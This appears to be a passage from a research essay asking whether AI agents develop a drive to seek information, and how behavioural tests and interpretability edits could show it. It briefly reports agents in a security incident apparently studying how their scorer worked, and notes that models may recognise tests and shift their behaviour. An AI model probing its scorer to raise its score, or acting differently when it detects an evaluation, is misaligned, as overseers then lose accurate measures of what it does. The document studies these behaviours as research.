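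These costs fall on whoever runs the model. If training rewards only correct answers, a search call doesn't itself reduce the agent's reward, and an agent that uses search purely as a tool has no reason to skip a call that can't make its answer worse. Excess search under these conditions therefore isn't evidence of a drive. Search reduced success on unanswerable questions, but a model that has learned that searching usually helps might well search there anyway, so those results suggest mistaken tool use.

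In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) argue more directly that models use tools mistakenly because they misjudge what they know. On simple math problems, which models could usually solve unaided, 16 models averaged 0.93 tool calls per problem, and most did worse with tools than without. Part of that drop may come from how the problems were sorted, because the same unaided attempts were used both to classify problems as simple and to score the models without tools. But Qwen3-8B, a small open model, averaged 2.2 calls on problems it nearly always solved unaided and often made none on problems it almost never solved.

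A model with a drive to reduce uncertainty should make more calls on hard problems, provided it can tell when it is uncertain. If it can't, it could misplace its calls whether it makes them from a drive or only as a means to correct answers. Training a larger model to prefer correct solutions with few calls cut its tool use by 82.8% and slightly improved its accuracy. This shows that the removed calls were unnecessary, but the training could have weakened either a habit or a drive. Zeng and colleagues also found that adding efficiency to the reward cut calls by more than 60% without reducing accuracy, which confirms how much rewarding correctness alone contributes to unnecessary calls.

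The agents in *Spurious Tool Use* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) learned something closer to a habit. The researchers trained them on 500 factual questions, where web search helped, and 500 math problems, where it didn't. In one version, every factual question carried a label that looked like the name of a web index. When the researchers later put this label on grade-school math problems, the share of problems on which the agents searched rose from 0.9% to 40.1%. Labels that suggested programming had little effect when the researchers attached them to the math problems instead, apparently because the agents hadn't learned that task well.

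The label, not the problem, triggered these searches, as in a habit. But programming labels had little effect when they accompanied the factual questions, so the label's meaning matters. An agent might take the name of a web index as a sign that the answer is online, in which case searching would still be a tool, used by mistake. Testing a new label with the same meaning would help distinguish the two explanations, as the porthole does for the door agent. A penalty of 0.5 for each unnecessary call during training removed nearly all of the effect.

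*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) provides the best test of whether agents act on what they know. The researchers gave seven agents questions that required facts from two paragraphs, and a search tool that sometimes returned only irrelevant text. The agents could take eight actions. When the researchers questioned separate copies of the conversation, the agents called the failing tool's results useless 97–100% of the time. But after five such results in a row, five of the seven agents stopped to answer on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 stopped to answer on one of 284 questions, although it answered 114 of them correctly when the researchers forced it to stop there.

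The agents initially had no stated reason to save calls, so Zhang and colleagues added a penalty of 0.05 per call, against a reward of 1 for a correct answer, and told the agents how many actions they had. The three smallest models still waited until their last action to answer. Even without the penalty, answering after five useless results succeeded 15–17% of the time, while continuing succeeded at most 7% of the time. Once the penalty was added, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered almost every question, but whether it had found useful evidence made little difference. Only Qwen3-32B, a larger open model, partly followed its own judgments.

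Habit, triggered by an unanswered question, best explains why the agents kept using a failing source. A simple mistaken belief doesn't explain it well, because the agents recognized the failures and some continued even when their own estimates favored answering. A drive for information explains it no better. When Zhang and colleagues added a working backup source, Llama-3.1-8B had switched to it on only 17% of questions by the fourth action, even though the failing source provided no information. However, the two Qwen3 models switched at the first useless result, and Claude Sonnet 5 partly followed the evidence without prompting, so the finding may not extend to stronger agents.

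*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports that prompts discouraging tool use reduced calls on hard tasks that needed them as well as on easy ones. An agent that called tools only when they were useful enough would drop the least useful calls first. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that strong penalties early in training may teach agents to avoid tools altogether, so an agent that rarely searches has not necessarily learned when searching is useful.

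*Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) provides evidence against general curiosity. The researchers planted solutions in agents' environments, and the agents regularly found but ignored them. We might expect an agent that valued finding things out to investigate these solutions, and an agent that used information well as a tool would also have benefited from them.

None of these experiments put a single agent through all four tests. Agents predicted more than they needed to for reward mostly because they had wrongly learned that it would help or because they continued out of habit, and some of this extra prediction did not reduce their reward.

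Real incidents are harder to interpret. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents in a security incident seemed to act mainly to understand how their scorer worked. This doesn't show a terminal drive, because understanding a scorer is an obvious way to get a better score. The evidence would be stronger if agents gave something up to keep studying a scorer after their scores were final and they expected never to encounter it again.

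### How the tests can mislead

An unfamiliar test can make a tool look like a drive. Suppose the door agent doubts the sign and assigns probability *q* to only one door giving a reward. Guessing is then worth 1 − 0.5*q*, and looking is worth 0.9 after a deduction of 0.1, so the agent should look whenever *q* is above 0.2. If *q* is 0.3, it looks when the deduction is 0.1, stops looking when the deduction is 0.3, and uses the porthole, just like an agent with a drive. Only experience in the changed room separates the two, because the agent without the drive stops looking once it trusts the sign. Even then, an agent that thinks the rules could change back at any moment may have a reason to keep checking.

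Confusion can have a similar effect. An agent that has never seen a room where both doors lead to reward may behave oddly there for reasons unrelated to information. A useful control introduces an equally unfamiliar change, such as differently shaped doors, without altering the value of looking.

An agent may also recognize that it is being tested. Schulz and Scheuber recall the psychologist Martin Orne's finding that people who pick up on what an experimenter expects can produce the expected result. A language model that reads about the price of a search may take it as a hint to search less, which would make a drive look weaker than it is. This could partly explain Claude Haiku 4.5's response to a stated price. Experimenters can reduce the problem by building the tests into ordinary tasks and making agents learn the price from experience.

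Asking a language model whether it enjoys finding things out is an unreliable test, because its training text contains countless people saying that they do. Schulz and Scheuber illustrate this with an experiment in which GPT-4's score on an anxiety questionnaire rose after it read about traumatic events and fell after it read a relaxation exercise. Three models from other developers predicted both changes when asked how a person would respond. The scores therefore can't show whether GPT-4 had anything like anxiety or was continuing a familiar kind of text. Schulz and Scheuber reviewed 43 studies, and none of those that used a machine trained on text included a test to rule out the second explanation.

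They suggest a control that would also work for curiosity. The experimenter gives an untrained copy of the model a written account of the other copy's training. If both copies then claim to enjoy investigating, the claim is no evidence that training created a drive. Zhang and colleagues' agents show a separate problem, since they described search results accurately but then ignored them when acting.

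Schulz and Scheuber doubt that behavior alone could settle the question, even in their own devaluation experiment, because an agent can solve such a simple task in many ways. They would learn the most by silencing the pathway from cue to response inside the network and checking whether the agent then stops working for the worthless outcome.

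## What interpretability could show

Interpretability researchers study the processes behind an agent's choices directly, by reading and changing its network's internal activity. They could find evidence of a drive by showing that uncertainty causes an agent to seek information independently of the reward it expects. Researchers have tried parts of such an experiment on agents in mazes and on language models, and have run into most of its difficulties.

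### What would count as internal evidence

Suppose the door agent's network represents how uncertain the agent is about the token's location and how much task reward it expects from each action. Let *I* be the number of bits of uncertainty that a look would resolve, and let R_look and R_open be the rewards the agent expects if it looks first or opens a door at once. The agent looks when

R_look + *wI* > R_open

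The window resolves one bit, so *w* means the same as before. If *w* is zero, uncertainty can affect the choice only by changing the reward estimates. A representation of uncertainty, or of expected information, is therefore internal evidence of a drive if it makes looking more likely while both reward estimates stay fixed.

Without that last condition, an agent that uses prediction only as a tool would pass the test. If a researcher edits such an agent's network in the original room so that it represents the token's location as known, R_open rises from 0.5 to 1. That is more than the 0.9 the agent expects from looking, so it stops looking. Its uncertainty had caused it to look, but only by affecting the reward it expected. The agents that Rentschler and Roberts trained on reward alone also sought information, so finding that uncertainty affects an agent's actions is not enough to show that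 prediction has become a goal.

### Uncertainty that a probe can read

Finding a world model is even weaker evidence that prediction has become a goal, because an agent that uses prediction only as a tool needs one too. Finding uncertainty with a probe is just as weak. An ideal planner that doesn't value information for its own sake still tracks its uncertainty at every step, so a probe could detect it as easily as in an agent that does.

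A probe may also detect information the network doesn't use. Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, studied two language models answering multiple-choice questions. They measured uncertainty by the entropy of the model's probabilities for the four answers, which is highest when the model gives all four the same probability. They separated the models' activity into features using sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express activity as a combination of a few patterns from a large set.

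The researchers then found uncertainty features by comparing uncertain and confident answers that were all correct, and incorrectness features by comparing incorrect and correct answers that were all confident. Some features responded to both uncertainty and incorrectness.

Incorrectness features were reliably more active when the model was wrong. But in Llama-3.1-8B, switching them off one at a time left accuracy almost unchanged for 68% of the 137 features tested. By contrast, switching off a single uncertainty feature in a late layer lowered accuracy by about 10 percentage points. Switching off 55 of the features that responded to both incorrectness and uncertainty made the model much more confident, reducing average entropy from 0.82 to 0.21, but raised accuracy only from 61.9% to 63.0%.

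Patel and colleagues' design suits the door agent, but its categories can change with how the questions are split by uncertainty. When they divided questions at the median instead of comparing the most and least uncertain quarters, only 7.5% of Llama's incorrectness features stayed in that category. The models also couldn't look anything up, so the results can't show whether uncertainty makes them seek information.

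Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025), in *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, tested models on Little Alchemy 2, a game in which a player explores by combining elements such as water and fire to discover new ones. Most of the models chose elements largely by uncertainty, defined by how rarely the model had used an element. In Llama 3.1 70B, a feature in layer 2 correlated with this uncertainty at 0.73. Another feature, in layer 72, correlated at 0.55 with empowerment, which in this game means how many further discoveries an element makes possible.

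Switching off the empowerment feature made the model rely on empowerment even less. Switching off the uncertainty feature made most of its moves invalid, leaving too few valid ones to analyze. The uncertainty feature matters for playing the game, but its role in choosing what to explore is unknown. It might only track how often an element has appeared in the record of past moves. Discovering elements was also the model's task, so even a clear effect on exploration would not have distinguished a drive to explore from the pursuit of a good score.

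An agent can be certain about what to do and uncertain about the world, so it also matters which uncertainty a probe measures. *Controlling Large Language Model Agents with Entropic Activation Steering* (2024) measures uncertainty over actions in a two-armed bandit task, by sampling 25 responses per round and calculating how much the chosen actions vary. The door agent that looks every time is certain about looking but uncertain about the token, so a probe for indecision would miss its uncertainty.

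### The experiment on the door agent

To find separate representations of uncertainty and expected reward, a researcher needs rooms where the two vary independently. Suppose the token's worth varies in the original kind of room, where only one door has a token behind it, and that a note on the wall sometimes gives its location. Four situations then separate uncertainty from the reward for opening a door at once:

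| | Opening at once is worth 0.5 | Opening at once is worth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Location unknown | Token worth 1 | Token worth 2 |
| Location known | Token worth 0.5 | Token worth 1 |

The researcher freezes the agent's weights and then proceeds in five steps:

1. Train one probe to read whether the agent knows the token's location, and two more to read the rewards it expects from looking and from opening a door. Varying the penalty for looking helps to separate the two rewards. The agent should know these rooms well, because the reward probes must learn to read what it expects, which may differ from the true reward elsewhere.
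2. Move the agent to the changed room, where either door gives a reward of 1. Run it once with a note on the wall and once without. Copy the activity that represents uncertainty from the run with the note into the run without it. Researchers call this activation patching.
3. Read both reward estimates again. If the edit has changed either one, restore it to its earlier value before the rest of the network runs.
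4. Measure how often the agent looks and what overall score its network gives to looking. For comparison, copy activity from another run without a note, and separately add a random pattern of the same size.
5. In a fresh run, leave the uncertainty alone and set the estimate for opening a door to its true value of 1.

The four explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Before any edit | Uncertainty removed, reward estimates fixed | Uncertainty kept, opening set to 1 |
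|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | 0.9 against 1: opens a door | Opens a door | Opens a door |
| Mistaken tool | 0.9 against 0.5: looks | Looks | 0.9 against 1: stops looking |
| Habit | The window triggers the look | Looks | Looks |
| Terminal drive (*w* = 0.2) | 1.1 against 1: looks | 0.9 against 1: stops looking | Looks |

Removing the agent's uncertainty stops the behavior only if it comes from a drive to resolve that uncertainty. Correcting the agent's reward estimate stops it only if the agent is using prediction as a tool and has misjudged the reward. If the behavior is a habit, it continues after either edit. If no probe can find any uncertainty about the token in the changed room, a drive to resolve it becomes less likely, because a network can't act on something it doesn't represent.

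If the agent has the drive, its score for looking should fall from 1.1 to 0.9 when the researcher removes the uncertainty, while its estimate of the task reward stays at 0.9. This drop, *w*, should match the most reward the agent will give up for a useless look in behavioral tests. Agreement between the two measurements would be much stronger evidence than either alone. The score can also reveal a drive too weak to change the agent's choice. At *w* = 0.05, the agent opens a door with or without the edit, but its score for looking still falls from 0.95 to 0.9.

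The researcher should hold the estimate of task reward fixed, not the overall score, because a drive works by raising the overall score and fixing it would hide the drive. The four situations help to tell the two apart. When the task reward is the same, its estimate should be the same for a known and an unknown location, while the overall score would be higher by *w* when there is something to find out.

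### Editing what an agent is heading for

Researchers have made edits like these to an agent's goal. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined a network that had learned to reach a piece of cheese for reward. In training, the cheese was always within a five-by-five area at the top right of the maze. When it was somewhere else, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top right.

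Three distances, including how far the cheese was from the fork between the two routes, predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent reached the cheese. Always predicting that it would reach it was right 71.4% of the time. Mini and colleagues conclude that the agent has several goals and that the situation affects which one it pursues, much as shard theory would suggest.

About halfway through the network, its activity forms 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid that corresponds to the maze. The researchers found 11 channels that were active where the cheese was. They replaced the activity in these channels with activity from other mazes and checked whether the agent's most likely move at the fork changed. It did in 40% of cases when the other maze had cheese in a different place, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. Setting one of the 32,768 activations to a high value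 often sent the agent toward the matching part of the maze.

These channels affect what the agent does, but they represent where the cheese is, not how much the agent values it. The researchers also computed a "cheese vector," the difference in activity between a maze with cheese and the same maze without it. Subtracting this vector made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese, but often because it acted as if no cheese were there. Adding the vector didn't make the agent more likely to seek cheese.

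A similar error could spoil the door experiment. An edit that hid the window from the agent would stop it from looking, whatever it valued. So after removing the uncertainty, the researcher should check that the network still represents the window and what it shows.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for internal maps in GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model, as it moved through grids described in text. Their best probe identified the contents of about 70% of squares. It located the agent and the goal only roughly, with an average error that was usually no more than about two squares. Of the moves that were wrong in the real grid, 58% would have been right on the map the probe recovered. Some of these errors may therefore reflect mistaken beliefs rather than a different goal. But overall,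 the agent's moves fitted the real grid better than the recovered map, so the map is an imperfect record of what the agent believed.

When Arghal and colleagues put a useless key in the grid, the agent picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it toward the key. They suspect that the model had learned from text to associate keys with progress in games. Their probes tested for the agent, the goal, walls and open squares, so they can't show whether the model gave the key any value of its own.

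### Value and reward signals in language models

The door experiment also needs a representation of expected reward. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2024) reports signs of one in Llama 3 70B, a model trained to predict text. The model played a game in which it made two choices in a row and only the second earned reward. One feature correlated at 0.58 with the temporal-difference error of a Q-learning program fitted to the model's play. Switching that feature off made the model play worse and less like the program.

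In a second task from the same study, Llama read a record of another agent's moves through a grid and predicted what the agent would do next. Features in Llama tracked that agent's value estimates and errors, and switching off four of the error features made the predictions worse. A language model can therefore represent value to predict another agent's behavior without using it to choose its own goals, so a signal of this kind is not yet evidence of what those goals are.

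A third task had no reward. Llama read 401 names produced by a random walk among 15 connected places, and soon predicted each next place almost perfectly. Its features again matched a temporal-difference error, but this time the error was in predicting which places would come up later. Someone who finds such a signal in an agent therefore has to work out whether it tracks reward or the accuracy of the agent's expectations.

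In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) studied language models, some of which were trained with rewards for correct answers. They trained a probe to predict, before a model began its answer, whether the answer would be correct. The probe worked almost as well when it used fewer than 1% of the neurons in a layer. The researchers call these "value neurons".

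They then set the activity of the top 1% of value neurons to zero, one layer at a time. A 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a set of math problems fell from 75.2% to between 1.2% and 37.0%, depending on the layer. Doing the same to randomly chosen neurons left it at 74.6% on average. They also tested other tasks in one of the layers. Accuracy there fell by 16 to 40 percentage points on three reasoning tests but changed by less than 4 points on two tests of factual recall.

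The model may need an estimate of its chances to reason well, but the edit may also have damaged something else that reasoning depends on. Xu and colleagues call their causal evidence preliminary, partly because the chosen neurons may overlap with neurons that have unusually large activity. A more direct test would raise the estimated value of one option and see whether the model chooses it more often. Even then, a probe trained on correct answers would find only the value of being correct and would miss any separate value the model placed on finding things out.

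### When a means and an end use the same computation

The experiment assumes that a network keeps its estimate of task reward separate from any bonus for information. The network might instead give each plan a single score, with no record of why the plan scores well. The computation would then look the same whether the network valued gathering information as a means to reward or as an end in itself, and interpretability might seem to have nothing to find.

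This is a good reason not to search for a label that marks some values as terminal. After temporal-difference learning, the door agent's value for being informed is the number 1, which doesn't refer to the token. But scores that a network computes in the same way can depend on different things. If looking is a means, its advantage over opening a door at once should depend on the network representing that looking leads to the right door. The researcher can test this by editing the network so that it represents both doors as giving the reward, then measuring the advantage again.

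| Explanation | Advantage of looking, one door pays | Advantage of looking, both doors pay | What remains after adding back the 0.1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 | 0 |
| Terminal drive (*w* = 0.2) | 1.1 − 0.5 = 0.6 | 1.1 − 1 = 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Stored value that ignores the edit | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.5 |

The advantage falls by 0.5 for both the tool and the drive, because the agent with the drive also looks partly for the sake of the token. The remaining 0.2 is the value it places on looking apart from the token. This comparison uses only the overall scores, so it works even if the network never represents the bonus separately.

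A stored value doesn't change after the edit, even though it came entirely from the token, so by this measure alone it would look like an unusually strong drive. The researcher therefore also needs the behavioral tests with an unfamiliar window and with experience.

The look might also have consequences that the researcher hasn't removed. For example, knowing the token's location in one room might help the agent find it in the next. If the preference remains as the researcher removes known consequences one at a time, it becomes stronger evidence of a goal rather than a tool, but an overlooked consequence could still explain it.

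Designers could make the separation easier to study by training a network to predict task reward and information gain separately. The predictions would show how much information the agent expects from each plan, but researchers would still have to edit the network to find out how much that information affects the agent's choice.

### Backup copies, unnatural states and missing critics

An edit can fail because a network stores the same information in several places. In Mini and colleagues' mazes, moving the actual cheese steered the agent more reliably than editing all 11 cheese channels, so other parts of the network must track the cheese too. Arghal and colleagues could read a map from a single layer of GPT-OSS-20B, but in their preliminary tests, copying activity into the model changed its moves only when they did it in every layer at once. If the door agent keeps looking after an edit,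 it may have no drive or another copy of its uncertainty. The researcher can probe later layers to check whether the uncertainty has returned.

The opposite error is also possible, because an edit can put a network into a state it would never reach by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. Suppose a network's natural states fill a disc of radius *r* centered at (0, 0). Replacing the second coordinate of the state (*r*, 0) with that of the state (0, *r*) gives (*r*, *r*), which is outside the disc, at a distance of √2 times *r* from the center.

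Grant and colleagues found unnatural states of this kind with three common editing methods, including sparse autoencoders. Some are harmless because the difference doesn't affect the rest of the network. But others activate normally inactive pathways, which can produce exactly the behavior the researcher predicted. An edited door agent might stop looking because the edit disrupted its processing, and the researcher might mistake this for evidence of a drive.

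The changed room reduces this risk. An agent there can know where the token is and expect a reward of 1 from opening a door, so removing its uncertainty puts it in a state it could have reached by reading a note. In the original room, an agent that knows where a token worth 1 is would never expect only 0.5 from opening a door, so removing its uncertainty while holding its estimate at 0.5 would create a much less natural state.

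*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score responses in training, includes a check for unnatural states. It records the mean μ and covariance Σ of normal activity, then measures how far the edited activity *a* is from it:

D = √[(*a* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*a* − μ)]

By default, the library flags any state where D is above 2. The threshold should depend on how many numbers the researcher edits, because ordinary activity across 32 dimensions typically has a D of about √32, or 5.7. Setting the threshold from normal runs that weren't used to calculate μ and Σ is safer. Grant and colleagues instead penalized unnatural states while training the edit. This kept edited states closer to natural ones, though they present it only as a first step.

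A trained agent may also have no value estimate to measure, if its designers discarded the critic, the part that learned the value function. Saving the critic helps only a little, because it learns to predict the training reward. Even if the policy has a drive to look, a perfectly accurate critic would show only that looking reduces reward.

A researcher can get around this by using the policy's own choices. If the agent chooses partly at random, with odds of looking of e^(*d*/τ) as in the earlier example, the logarithm of those odds is *d*/τ, where *d* is how much more the agent values looking than opening a door at once. The researcher can find τ by changing the reward for opening a door. If raising it by 0.1 lowers the logarithm by 1, then τ is 0.1. If removing the agent's uncertainty then lowers the logarithm by 2 while expected task reward stays fixed, the uncertainty added 0.2 to the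 value the agent placed on looking, even though no part of its network stores that number. The method fails if looking is a habit, because the researcher can't measure τ when changing the reward for opening a door doesn't affect how often the agent looks.
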